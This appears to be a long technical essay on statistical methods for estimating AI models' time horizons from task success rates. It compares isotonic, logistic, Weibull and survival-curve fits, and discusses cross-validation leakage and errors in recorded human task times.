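Barry's results are compatible with Nguyen and Fithian's. Barry tested a separate monotone spline for each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian tested splines with a shared shape, and these beat the fit that won Barry's comparison.

Barry's and Gulyas's results do conflict, because both compared separate isotonic fits with separate logistic ones. A likely explanation is that Gulyas's way of splitting the data favours flexible curves. He reports on his page that he used five folds, but not whether he split by run, task or task family. His code is public and should show which.

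Dividing individual runs at random would put runs from almost every task in both the fitting data and the left-out data. With six runs per task, the chance that all six land in the same fold is 1 in 3,125. An AI model's runs on one task usually have the same outcome, so the fitting data would often already include the outcome being predicted.

Including runs of the test tasks in the fitting data would help an isotonic fit much more than a logistic one. Suppose ten tasks form one isotonic block, and the AI model always solves five of them and never solves the other five. If some runs of every task are in the fitting data, the block's rate is 50%, and the average Brier score is 0.25. If the evaluator instead leaves out one task completely and the block's boundaries stay the same, the prediction is 44% for a task the AI model solves, because it solves only four of the other nine, and 56% for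 a task it can't solve. The average Brier score is then 0.31.

Removing one task would hardly change a logistic curve, because about 230 tasks determine its two parameters. If a sixth of the data came from blocks like this one, the shared runs alone would improve the isotonic Brier score by about 0.01, which is the whole gap Gulyas found.

Splitting the data by task would prevent this problem but leave a milder one. Families contain about three tasks on average, and with five random folds, when one task is left out, each other task in its family has about an 80% chance of being in the fitting data. If the two tasks have similar lengths, an isotonic fit can use the included task to predict the one left out. Only leaving out whole families tests how well the fit predicts a new kind of task.

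If Gulyas did divide the data by family, his result would be evidence for isotonic regression, and the conflict would need another explanation. The two analyses cover different sets of AI models and may weight tasks differently. Barry also tuned the isotonic fit only lightly, so a better version may have been possible.

Even then, the result would not show that isotonic regression is the best choice. Gulyas compared it with a logistic fit that has a separate slope for each AI model. Barry found that a shared slope predicts better than separate ones, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same on nearly every measure.

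### Flexible curves and noise

A fit can predict badly because its shape is wrong or because it follows chance patterns in the data. A more flexible curve reduces the first kind of error and increases the second.

In the earlier precision calculation for 228 independent tasks, the typical error in the fitted success rate near the 50% crossing is about 11 percentage points for an isotonic fit and 5 for a logistic fit when the true curve is logistic. These errors add about 0.011 and 0.002 to the expected Brier score. A logistic curve could therefore be off by about 9 percentage points at that length because of its shape and still predict as well as the isotonic fit. Similar tasks within families make the isotonic fit's disadvantage larger.

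Barry's results suggest that even one extra parameter per AI model can be too many. Slopes probably do differ between models, but estimating each one separately adds more error than it removes. Local smoothing did about as well as most of the logistic fits, perhaps because each of its estimates uses half of the data and so is much less noisy than an isotonic fit near the crossing.

With about 230 tasks, a separate flexible curve for each AI model is probably too noisy, but one flexible shape shared by all of them can improve predictions. Nguyen and Fithian's simpler spline model uses only four more parameters in total than the shared-slope logistic fit to all 26 AI models. The combined results are enough to estimate a few extra bends in the curve, which one model's results can't support.

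None of the three comparisons isolates the effect of sharing. That would require fitting shared and separate splines with the same knots and fitting criterion, then scoring both on the same left-out families. Each family would also have to be left out for every AI model at once, as Nguyen and Fithian did. Barry's procedure removes a family only for the AI model he is predicting. This is nearly harmless for a shared slope, because the other AI models' runs on that family can affect only one number, but a shared spline could bend to fit those runs.

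### Good predictions and wrong horizons

A fit can predict well on average and still misplace an AI model's horizon, because most tasks are much too easy or much too hard for any given AI model, and predicting those well doesn't require locating the horizon accurately.

The elementary score avoids this problem but is very noisy for a single AI model. Suppose the true curve falls by 0.125 per doubling at the 50% horizon, and the suite has 14 tasks per doubling, each of which the AI model either always or never solves. If an evaluator compares the true horizon with one twice as long, only the 14 tasks between them affect the comparison, and the AI model solves about 44% of those on average. There is about a 23% chance that it solves eight or more, which gives the wrong horizon the better score, and about a 19% chance of a tie. The score would therefore fail to detect a factor-of-two error in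 roughly two suites out of five.

Pooling many AI models, as Nguyen and Fithian did, reduces this noise, but the result describes a method's average performance and doesn't show which of two horizons is right for a particular AI model. To find that out, an evaluator needs more tasks with lengths between the two horizons.

Cross-validation also can't show which trend will continue. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four trends in AI ability over time. Their cross-validated log scores, summed over the data, differed by at most about six points, but their forecasts diverged widely. The scores were close because they measure fit to past results, and the four trends differ mainly in their predictions for the future.

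The left-out tasks come from the same suite as the tasks in the fit, so a good score is only weak evidence of good performance on longer or different work. All three comparisons also predate the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, so they can't show which fit would predict its results best.

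## When is a falling curve the wrong assumption?

For METR's software tasks, average success clearly falls as tasks get longer, although it may level off or rise over short ranges of task length. In some other domains, it hardly falls. Errors in the recorded human times make the curve look flatter than it is, whichever fit the evaluator uses.

### Average success and single tasks

The success curve shows the average success rate for tasks of each length, and monotone regression assumes only that this average falls as tasks get longer. Some longer tasks can still be easier than some shorter ones.

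In METR's data, AI models tend to do worse on longer tasks, but not on every longer task. If success fell with every increase in task length, the rank correlation between the two would be −1. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* calculated −0.90 for METR's original tasks and −0.71 without the very short SWAA tasks.

Moss's estimate in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives an idea of how often a longer task is easier than a shorter one. If difficulty varies normally, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 4.7 in length, a task is easier than a task half as long about 38% of the time, and easier than one a tenth as long about 15% of the time. Errors in the recorded lengths probably inflate both figures.

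Average success can also rise when longer tasks are harder within every domain. For example, suppose an AI model has these success rates:

| | Security tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 40% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 70% |

If three quarters of the two-hour tasks are security tasks but only a quarter of the four-hour tasks are, average success rises from 50% to 60%. So whether the curve falls depends on the mix of tasks as well as the AI model.

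### Domains where length predicts little

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng looked for the same pattern outside METR's own task suite. They treated a horizon as meaningless on a benchmark if more than half of the AI models had a slope b below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, the odds of failure rise by only 28% with each doubling of task length. The average slope on METR's own tasks was about 0.6, or a rise of 82% per doubling.

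Competitive programming passed easily, with a stronger relationship between task length and success than METR's suite, but questions about videos didn't pass. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On another video benchmark, AI models usually scored higher on longer clips (15 to 60 seconds) than on shorter ones (8 to 15 seconds).

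Irrelevant footage might explain this, so Kwa and Cheng ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to watch. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points per doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. They suspect that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video.

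On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Price should roughly track an engineer's hours, and Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026 that he still didn't know why it failed to predict success. Neither this result nor the one for video length directly tests human time, because a person can skip through a long video and clients may set prices for reasons other than the amount of work. The results are good evidence against using video length or price as a substitute for timing people.

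The relationship can also depend on the AI model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the time humans needed seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. An evaluator can't assume that a curve that falls for one generation of AI models will also fall for the next.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test outside software. In it, 41 AI models wrote answers to 12,078 examples of text-based work tasks from a US government list of occupations. People with experience in each occupation judged whether a manager would accept the answer without edits, and estimated how long the task would take a person. Across more than 60,000 judgements, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, which is a slope b of about 0.08 per doubling, a third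 of METR's cut-off.

A time horizon is not very informative when the curve is this flat. The pooled fit crosses 50% at about 100 hours and 80% at less than three seconds, although the data contain almost no tasks under six minutes. One extra percentage point of success would lengthen the 50% horizon by about 40%, compared with about 5% at METR's typical slope.

Mertens and colleagues also fitted each of 22 job families separately. Success fell significantly with length in 11 of them, while the slopes for the other 11 were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Five of those 11 had slightly positive estimates, but no family showed clear evidence of a rise. Some of the 11 have few observations, but healthcare practitioners had 5,235 judgements and a slope of only −0.06 per tenfold increase in length, with a standard error of 0.07. Controlling for occupation changed the overall slope from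 −0.24 to −0.17, so part of the overall decline comes from differences between occupations.

Subject matter can't fully explain the difference from METR's results. Computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of 0.29 per tenfold increase in task length, compared with 1.08 when Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data. The form of the tasks may matter more. Each prompt in their study gave all the necessary information in about 150 words, and the AI models had to answer in at most 700. A task that takes a worker several days may lose much of its difficulty when condensed this way. Mertens and colleagues instead emphasise that METR's tasks have more clearly defined solutions.

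### A gap between two and four hours

A falling curve can also be wrong over a short range of task lengths, even when it holds for the suite as a whole. In METR's original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% (±15 points) of tasks that take one to two hours, but on none that take two to four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the two-to-four-hour group had only six tasks, mostly security contests in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string.

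METR's logistic fit gave a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, although the AI model succeeded more than half the time on tasks of one to two hours. The model failed every task in the next group, which pulled the curve below the 95% confidence intervals for the 30-to-60-minute and one-to-two-hour groups. An isotonic fit to the grouped rates could stay at 60% and then drop, which would put the horizon nearer two hours.

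So far the rates only fall. They would break the assumption if the AI model did better again on longer tasks, as in this hypothetical case with equal numbers of tasks in each group:

| Task length | Observed success | Isotonic fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 15 minutes | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| 1 to 2 hours | 60% | 60% | 48% |
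| 2 to 4 hours | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 30% | 15% | 17% |
| 8 to 16 hours | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| **50% horizon** | | **99 minutes** | **78 minutes** |

The logistic fit spreads the effect of the gap over the neighbouring groups. In the isotonic fit, the gap doesn't affect the estimates for shorter tasks, but PAVA pools the groups on either side of the rise into a single estimate of 15%. The curve would be the same for an AI model that actually succeeded on 15% of tasks throughout the range from two to eight hours.

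Pooling can hide a much larger reversal. If the AI model succeeded on 90% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, PAVA would pool the two groups at 45%, and the interpolated 50% horizon would be only about two and a quarter hours. Evaluators should therefore publish the observed success rate for each group within a block along with the fitted curve.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap could be due to chance. With a horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of 0.6, a logistic curve predicts about 29% success in the middle of the two-to-four-hour range. At that rate, the model would fail all six tasks 13% of the time if they were independent, and the real chance is higher because similar tasks tend to fail together. The post's author suspects instead that Anthropic had been cautious about training its models in cybersecurity because the skill can be dangerous. If so, the gap comes from the topic of the tasks, and other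 tasks of the same length might not show it.

### Checking the assumption

The simplest check is to plot observed success rates beside the fitted curve. Nguyen and Fithian did this with groups of tasks that each span a factor of four in human time. Groups this wide can also hide a reversal. One group runs from about two to eight and a half hours, so it would average the 0% and 30% in the table above much as PAVA does.

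Their error bars also treat all runs as independent. For 20 tasks with six runs each and 50% success, this gives a 95% interval of ±9 percentage points. If every run on a task has the same outcome, the correct interval is ±22 points. When an AI model fails every run, their formula gives an interval of zero width. An exact 95% interval for no successes on six independent tasks goes from 0% to 46%.

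A second check is to fit a smooth curve that is free to rise, such as two of those Alexander Barry of METR compared, the local linear fit and the rolling average. The smoothing window has to be narrower than the feature the evaluator is looking for. For example, averaging each group in the table with its two neighbours gives 43% at one to two hours, 30% at two to four and 13% at four to eight, so the reversal disappears. Barry's local linear fit has a very wide window, so it could easily miss a gap one doubling wide.

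Formal tests measure how surprising the data would be if the curve never rose. Bowman, Jones and Gijbels proposed one in 1998 that uses the width of the smoothing window. The evaluator widens the window until the smoothed curve no longer rises anywhere, then simulates data from that curve to see whether they normally need so wide a window. Ghosal, Sen and van der Vaart's 2000 test compares pairs of nearby observations. For task lengths, it would count how often the longer task in a pair has the better result and look for the part of the range where this happens most.

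Later work offers several alternatives:

- *Testing convex hypotheses on the mean of a Gaussian vector* compares the averages of neighbouring groups, or the slopes of lines fitted over short intervals.
- *Central limit theorems for the Lₚ-error of smooth isotonic estimators* (2018) measures the distance between a smoothed monotone fit and an unconstrained one, which turns the second check into a test.
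- Scott, Shively and Walker (2013), in *Nonparametric Bayesian testing for monotonicity*, compare the evidence for monotone and non-monotone splines, starting from an explicit prior probability that the curve is monotone.
- *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (2012) allows for several explanatory variables, so an evaluator could in principle test whether success falls with length once topic is taken into account.

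All of these tests have little power on a suite of METR's size. Suppose an evaluator compares two neighbouring ranges of task length with 30 tasks each, and the AI model either always or never solves each task. Thirty tasks is about as many as Time Horizon 1.1 would have in two doublings of task length if its lengths were evenly spread. The table gives the chance that a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a rise in the true success rate.

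| True rise in success | Chance of detection with 30 tasks in each range | Tasks needed in each range for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 35% to 45% | 20% | About 290 |
| 30% to 50% | 47% | About 70 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the evaluator knows which task lengths to check and that the tasks are independent. A test that searches the whole range needs stronger evidence at any one length. *Testing Un-Separated Hypotheses by Estimating a Distance* (2013) simulates a falling curve with a small bump, and predicts that the bump will be hard to detect in small datasets.

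A suite that passes such a test could therefore still contain a sizeable reversal. For an isotonic fit, a reversal matters mainly if it lies near the crossing, since one elsewhere leaves the horizon almost unchanged. If the rates near the crossing come from a handful of similar tasks, passing the test is only weak evidence that there is no reversal there.

### How errors in human times flatten the curve

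Every method so far takes task lengths as given, but many of those lengths are rough. Barry's 80% error ranges are a factor of about 3 for individual human times, based on tasks that several people had completed, and about 4 for researchers' estimates, based on tasks that also had a later measured time. Averaging people's times reduces the error, and 80% of three-person averages should be within a factor of about 1.8.

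Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks, including most of the longest ones, have no usable human time and rely on an expert's estimate instead. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* says that METR's data list the easy version of one of the contributor's tasks at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. With those lengths, a monotone fit must predict that an AI model does no better on the easy version than on the hard one.

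Such errors blur the success curve. Suppose an AI model solves every task whose true length is under two hours and no task that is longer. If all the recorded lengths are estimates with the error Barry found, and tasks are spread evenly on the log scale, the success rates by recorded length are:

| Recorded length | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 75% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% |

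The true success rate drops sharply at two hours, but the recorded curve is blurred into a gradual decline. The 50% horizon is still two hours, while the 80% horizon has fallen from two hours to about 50 minutes. Isotonic regression does not correct this error, because it assumes only that the curve falls, and the recorded curve does. Adding more tasks would only estimate the recorded curve more precisely.

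Random errors in recorded task lengths don't usually create a reversal by themselves. If the true curve falls and every recorded length has the same bell-shaped error on the log scale, average success still falls with recorded length. A reversal can appear when some lengths are much less reliable than others. For example, a cluster of tasks with badly overestimated lengths could create a bump in the curve among longer tasks with accurate times.

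Errors in the recorded task lengths affect the 50% horizon mainly when it falls near the longest tasks in the suite. The longest recorded lengths are more likely to be overestimates, so these tasks are probably shorter on average than METR's data suggest. That would make the estimated horizon too long for an AI model that solves many of them.

Barry lowered every task length above eight hours to exactly eight. The 50% horizons of recent AI models fell by 10% to 15%, though some were still above eight hours. He took this as a sign that the results did not depend on gross overestimates of the longest tasks. But with no task longer than eight hours, the horizons above eight hours came from extending the logistic curve beyond the data. An isotonic fit to the same data would have given only a lower limit for them.

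### Correcting the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6

Errors in the task lengths can't be removed, so simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) adds more and uses the change in the results to estimate what they would be without any. Barry multiplied the recorded lengths of all but the SWAA tasks by random errors of increasing size, generated 200 datasets at each level, and refitted the curves. He then fitted an exponential trend to the horizons and extended it back to the point where the lengths would contain no error.

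The correction shortened the 50% horizon from Opus 4.6's logistic fit by 36%. On the exponential trend, doubling the variance of the errors would therefore lengthen the horizon by about 57%. The table gives the corrected horizons for all five fits.

| Fit | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7 hours 38 minutes | −36% | 1 hour 16 minutes | +9% |
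| Logistic with a ceiling | 7 hours 4 minutes | −37% | 1 hour 25 minutes | +11% |
| Logistic, shared slope | 7 hours 51 minutes | −6% | 1 hour 30 minutes | −6% |
| Weibull | 6 hours 49 minutes | −39% | 1 hour 14 minutes | +9% |
| Local linear | None | – | 1 hour 23 minutes | +23% |

The 50% horizons from the four parametric fits originally ranged from about 8 to 12 hours, but after the correction they are all within about an hour of each other. Part of the apparent disagreement about the curve's shape may therefore have come from differences in how sensitive the fits are to errors in task length. The shared-slope fit is the least sensitive, probably because the other AI models' results keep those errors from flattening Opus 4.6's curve.

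Barry didn't apply the correction to an isotonic fit. An isotonic fit would probably have the same problem as the local linear fit, which has no corrected 50% horizon because its curve sometimes failed to cross 50%.

All these corrections are very uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as he thinks the data already contain, the change in Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. He couldn't rule out any correction between zero and a 60% reduction. For AI models before Opus 4.5, the errors made little difference to the 50% horizon, but they consistently shortened the 80% horizon.

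### Errors shared by many tasks

In a November 2026 LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and doubling times. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. The systematic error he considered changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 but hardly changed the doubling times.

If everyone METR timed were twice as fast as a typical professional, every recorded task length would be half what it should be. Isotonic regression, fitted with PAVA, would still form the same blocks with the same success rates, so every horizon would also be half what it should be, but the doubling time would be correct.

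An error that grows with task length changes the doubling time, though usually not by much. Kwa points out that METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If METR's length estimates were accurate for the shortest tasks and the overestimate grew steadily to a factor of two for the longest, the real doubling time would be about 8% longer than the measured one.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error, which would arise if METR's more skilled participants tended to work on the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the easier ones, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart suggests. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has raised the concern that METR's time estimates for the longest tasks may be systematically too long or too short. That would change the long-run trend little, but METR could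 be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

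## What do survival curves add, and can the data tell them apart?

Survival curves offer a possible explanation of why success falls with task length. They assume that a run can fail at any point, and their shape shows whether failure becomes more or less likely as the run continues. Pass/fail results can't determine which is true, although running each task several times gives some information.

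### Success as survival

In the survival interpretation, an AI model that completes a task that takes a person two hours has survived two hours of human work, regardless of how long the model took.

A run shows only whether the AI model made a fatal mistake before the task ended, not when it made one. If the model fails a two-hour task, the mistake came within two hours, and if it succeeds, the mistake would have come later, if at all. Statisticians call such records current status data. *Likelihood based inference for current status data on a grid* (2012) gives the example of researchers who kill mice at set times and examine them for tumours. The examination shows whether a tumour had started by then, but not when it started.

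*Nonparametric Least Squares Estimators for Interval Censoring* (Groeneboom, 2025) explains that the maximum-likelihood estimate for such data is the isotonic regression of the failures on time. An evaluator who fits an isotonic curve to success rates has therefore already computed the maximum-likelihood survival curve.

Reading the fit as a survival curve requires assuming that the time of failure doesn't depend on the task's length. The AI must be no more likely to fail in the first hour of an eight-hour task than over the whole of a one-hour task. An ordinary success curve doesn't need this assumption, because it only describes how average success varies with length.

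The main quantity in survival analysis is the hazard, the chance that a run that has survived so far will fail in the next minute of human work. A staircase fit gives no usable estimate of the hazard, which would be zero within each block and infinite at each drop. Groeneboom, Jongbloed and Witte (2010), in *Maximum smoothed likelihood estimation and smoothed maximum likelihood estimation*, solve this by smoothing either the data or the isotonic fit before calculating the hazard.

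### Exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves

Parametric survival curves are special cases of a falling curve. Three families have been important in the debate over AI models.

| Curve | Success rate at length t | Hazard as the work goes on | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^(−t/h) | Constant | 0.322 |
| Weibull | exp(−(t/s)^κ) | Falls if κ < 1, rises if κ > 1 | 0.322^(1/κ) |
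| Log-logistic | 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) | Falls if β ≤ 1, rises and then falls if β > 1 | 4^(−1/β) |

Here h is the 50% horizon, and 0.322 is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5. The log-logistic curve is the same as METR's logistic fit, with β = b/ln 2, so the fit's typical slope of 0.6 per doubling corresponds to β = 0.87. The exponential curve has one parameter, so its ratio is the same for every AI model.

### Ord's half-life

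In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that each AI model has a constant hazard per minute of human time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An AI model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the success rate. Ord suggested that this happens because a task is a chain of subtasks, all of which must succeed, and AI models are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

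He drew exponential curves over METR's results for six AI models and judged by eye that they fitted about as well as the logistic ones, with one parameter fewer. He called for a formal comparison. An exponential curve fitted the results of METR's human participants less well. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% on 12-hour tasks if the hazard is constant, but their actual rate there was above 20%.

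The exponential curve has some support outside METR's suite. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested it on 50 computational mathematics problems, using the five fastest human solvers to set each problem's length. They grouped the problems into bins and compared the logarithm of the success rate with human time. A constant hazard predicts a straight line, and a straight line fit with a median R² of 0.92 across 22 AI configurations. Holmes and Schmitt call this moderate support. However, binning removes much of the scatter, and a high R² doesn't show that another falling curve would fit worse.

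### Hamilton's Weibull fits

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that he found a shape parameter κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for humans. A shape below one would mean that an AI model becomes less likely to fail per minute the further it gets into a task, and the lower value for humans would mean that this effect is stronger in people.

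Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dated 4 February 2026, where he wrote that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He gave little weight to the Weibull curve's better fit, because a Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so always fits at least as well. He was convinced because κ was significantly below one for every AI model.

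The log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. The choice matters most at high success rates, and he reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one.

The gap at 99% can be much smaller than twentyfold. With κ = 0.6 and the same 50% horizon, curves that differ twentyfold at 99% already differ about twofold at 80%. METR's two fits for Claude Opus 4.6 nearly agree at both 50% and 80%, and extending them gives 99% horizons of about 19 seconds for the log-logistic curve and 8 seconds for the Weibull. Neither figure is a measurement of reliability, because both come from extending curves that depend largely on results from much longer tasks.

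### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Zhao objects that the success curve combines how the hazard changes within a task with how tasks differ from one another. Ord had raised this possibility himself in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Suppose an AI model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. Each task has a constant hazard, 2.3% per minute for the hard tasks and 0.3% for the easy ones, so the average hazard starts at 1.3% per minute. By two hours, the model would have failed 94% of the hard tasks but only 29% of the easy ones. Most of the surviving runs are then on easy tasks, and the average hazard has dropped to 0.45% per minute. A Weibull fit would show a falling hazard even though the hazard of each task is constant.

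Zhao shows that this can fully account for a typical success curve. Any log-logistic curve with β ≤ 1, and any Weibull curve with κ ≤ 1, exactly matches the curve from some mixture of constant-hazard tasks. In data he simulated from such a mixture, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, even lower than Hamilton's values for AI models.

He then lets the hazard change within tasks. Each task has an unobserved difficulty Z, and the probability of completing a task of length t is

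exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

Within a task, the hazard falls if the shape k is less than 1, stays constant if k = 1 and rises if k > 1. With a suitable spread of difficulties, a log-logistic success curve can come from any k ≥ β, and a Weibull curve from any k ≥ κ.

A Weibull fit of 0.6 therefore shows only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. Measuring the success curve more accurately wouldn't help, because all three can produce the same curve. A steep enough success curve can rule out a constant or falling hazard within tasks, but no log-logistic or Weibull curve can rule out a rising one.

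### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of a task share its difficulty, so how often they agree provides information that the average success rate doesn't. If the hazard rises within tasks, success on each task drops more abruptly with length. For the overall curve to still decline gradually, tasks must differ widely in difficulty, and the more they differ, the more often two runs of the same task agree.

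In Zhao's model, the curve for two runs both succeeding is the single-run curve moved 1/k doublings to the left. The table uses his example of a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8 and assumes a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Within-task shape k | Hazard within a task | One run succeeds at two hours | Both of two runs succeed at two hours | Length at which both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
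| 0.8 | Falls | 50% | 33% | 50 minutes |
| 1 | Constant | 50% | 36% | 60 minutes |
| 2 | Rises | 50% | 43% | 85 minutes |

The three cases have identical success curves at every length, and only the results for pairs of runs differ.

A falling hazard looks unlikely on this model because METR's runs agree too often. Zhao cites an October 2026 preprint in which Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, and a falling hazard would make it shorter still.

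Zhao's own estimates agree with this. In the main analysis of Time Horizon 1.1, the 95% interval for k was entirely above one for nine of the ten strongest AI models. For Claude Opus 4.6, k was about 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4, although β was only about 0.6. Its repeated runs suggest a rising hazard, even though its success curve alone would suggest a falling one.

These estimates depend on several assumptions:

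- Given the task, runs are independent. If a shared fault makes several runs fail together, they agree more often and k looks too high.
- The mix of difficulties is the same at every task length.
- The overall success curve is log-logistic.
- The number of times METR ran a task doesn't depend on how the AI model did, except in ways that leave the relationship between the two curves intact.
- The early part of a long task is as hard as a short task would be. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

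The result does not hold under all of them. When Zhao used only tasks that humans had completed and METR had timed, none of the ten intervals in Time Horizon 1.1 was entirely above one. When he compared only pairs of runs from different batches, to guard against shared faults, five AI models had enough data, and three of them still had intervals above one. When he replaced the log-logistic curve with a free monotone one, every interval was consistent with a constant hazard. The monotone fit removes the questionable assumption of a log-logistic shape, but METR's data are too sparse to give a useful answer without that assumption.

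### The same steps in a longer task

Repeated runs can't check the prefix assumption, because each of METR's tasks has only one length. Zhao proves that if longer versions of a task never have a higher success rate, some survival curve that satisfies the assumption will always match the final results. A falling success curve therefore can't confirm the assumption, however regular the decline, though a real rise would refute it.

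He therefore tested the assumption on artificial tasks. An AI model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and had to apply a simple formula 24 or 48 times, using each result in the next step. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

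The effect was in the same direction in three further experiments, one of which used a different AI model. Longer coefficient lists in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on the other model. The same steps were harder because they were part of a larger task.

This can mislead a survival analysis of final results. In one experiment, fitting the final results across task lengths gave a shape k of 7.5, while tracking errors within the long runs gave 4.2. If METR's longer tasks also have more demanding instructions or larger files to read, Zhao's estimates of k for leading AI models could be too high for the same reason. The experiment didn't use agentic tasks, so it shows that the prefix assumption can fail but not how badly it fails in METR's suite.

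### Task length as an opponent's rating

In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton explains the decline without a hazard rate, by treating a run as a contest between the AI model and the task. Each competitor's Bradley–Terry score measures its strength, and the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two scores. Chess ratings are a logarithmic version of this score.

Hilton assumes that a longer task is harder because it is more likely to contain a very hard subtask. The task draws a set of random numbers in proportion to its length, and the AI model draws a set in proportion to its ability. The side with the highest number wins. If the AI model's ability corresponds to h minutes, it wins with probability

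h / (h + t)

This is a log-logistic curve with β = 1, so the 80% horizon should be a quarter of the 50% horizon for every AI model. In METR's original data, estimates of β for AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Most were slightly below one, which Hilton attributes to errors in task lengths. More recent AI models fit less well. Zhao's estimates for Time Horizon 1.1 imply a β of about 0.67 for GPT-5.2 and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6, although errors in the lengths of the longest tasks may have flattened those curves too.

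Ord replied that he expected better explanations to replace his constant hazard eventually. But he found it odd to compare only the highest numbers, and thought it more natural to assume that an AI model faces a series of challenges of varying difficulty and must pass them all. Hilton agrees that an ideal account would give longer tasks both more subtasks and harder ones, but doubts the data could support the extra parameters.

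A constant hazard within each task also produces exactly Hilton's curve if hazards vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. An AI model might therefore fail because of the hardest part of a task or because it faces a steady risk of error throughout. These two explanations would call for different improvements, but they predict the same success rate at every task length.

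### What a monotone fit can rule out

A monotone fit can show that a parametric family has the wrong shape, and some shapes would also rule out a class of mechanisms. If no task has a rising hazard, the average hazard can't rise either, because the hard tasks drop out of the average first. The risk accumulated before the 80% horizon is 32.2% of the risk accumulated before the 50% horizon, so if the hazard never rises, the 80% horizon can be at most 32.2% of the 50% horizon. A higher ratio would mean that the hazard rises within at least some tasks, if the prefix assumption holds. This argument doesn't require a log-logistic or Weibull curve.

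Five of the nine AI models in the earlier table of isotonic horizons exceed that limit, and Gemini 3 Pro is the highest at 70%. This is weak evidence of a rising hazard, since 70% is only 2.2 times the limit and the interval for each isotonic horizon extends a factor of three or more in either direction. Errors in human times usually lower the ratio, so they are more likely to hide a rising hazard than to create the appearance of one.

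The curve families are hard to tell apart using one AI model's results. An exponential curve and Hilton's curve with the same 50% horizon differ most at about four times that horizon, where they predict success rates of 6% and 20%. For the idealised suite of 228 independent tasks, an isotonic fit has a 95% margin of roughly 13 to 17 percentage points there, about as large as the gap itself. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 and a log-logistic curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons differ by at most about 9 points, at around 12 times the 50% horizon. For an AI model with a 12-hour horizon, that is a task length of about 144 hours, far longer than the longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1.

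Even a perfectly measured success curve would not show why success falls as tasks get longer. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and building tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps. Checkpoints would show roughly when a run failed, but the resulting data would require more than ordinary isotonic regression. Groeneboom explains that with more than one observation time per run, least squares and maximum likelihood no longer give the same curve, and the maximum-likelihood fit requires an iterative algorithm.
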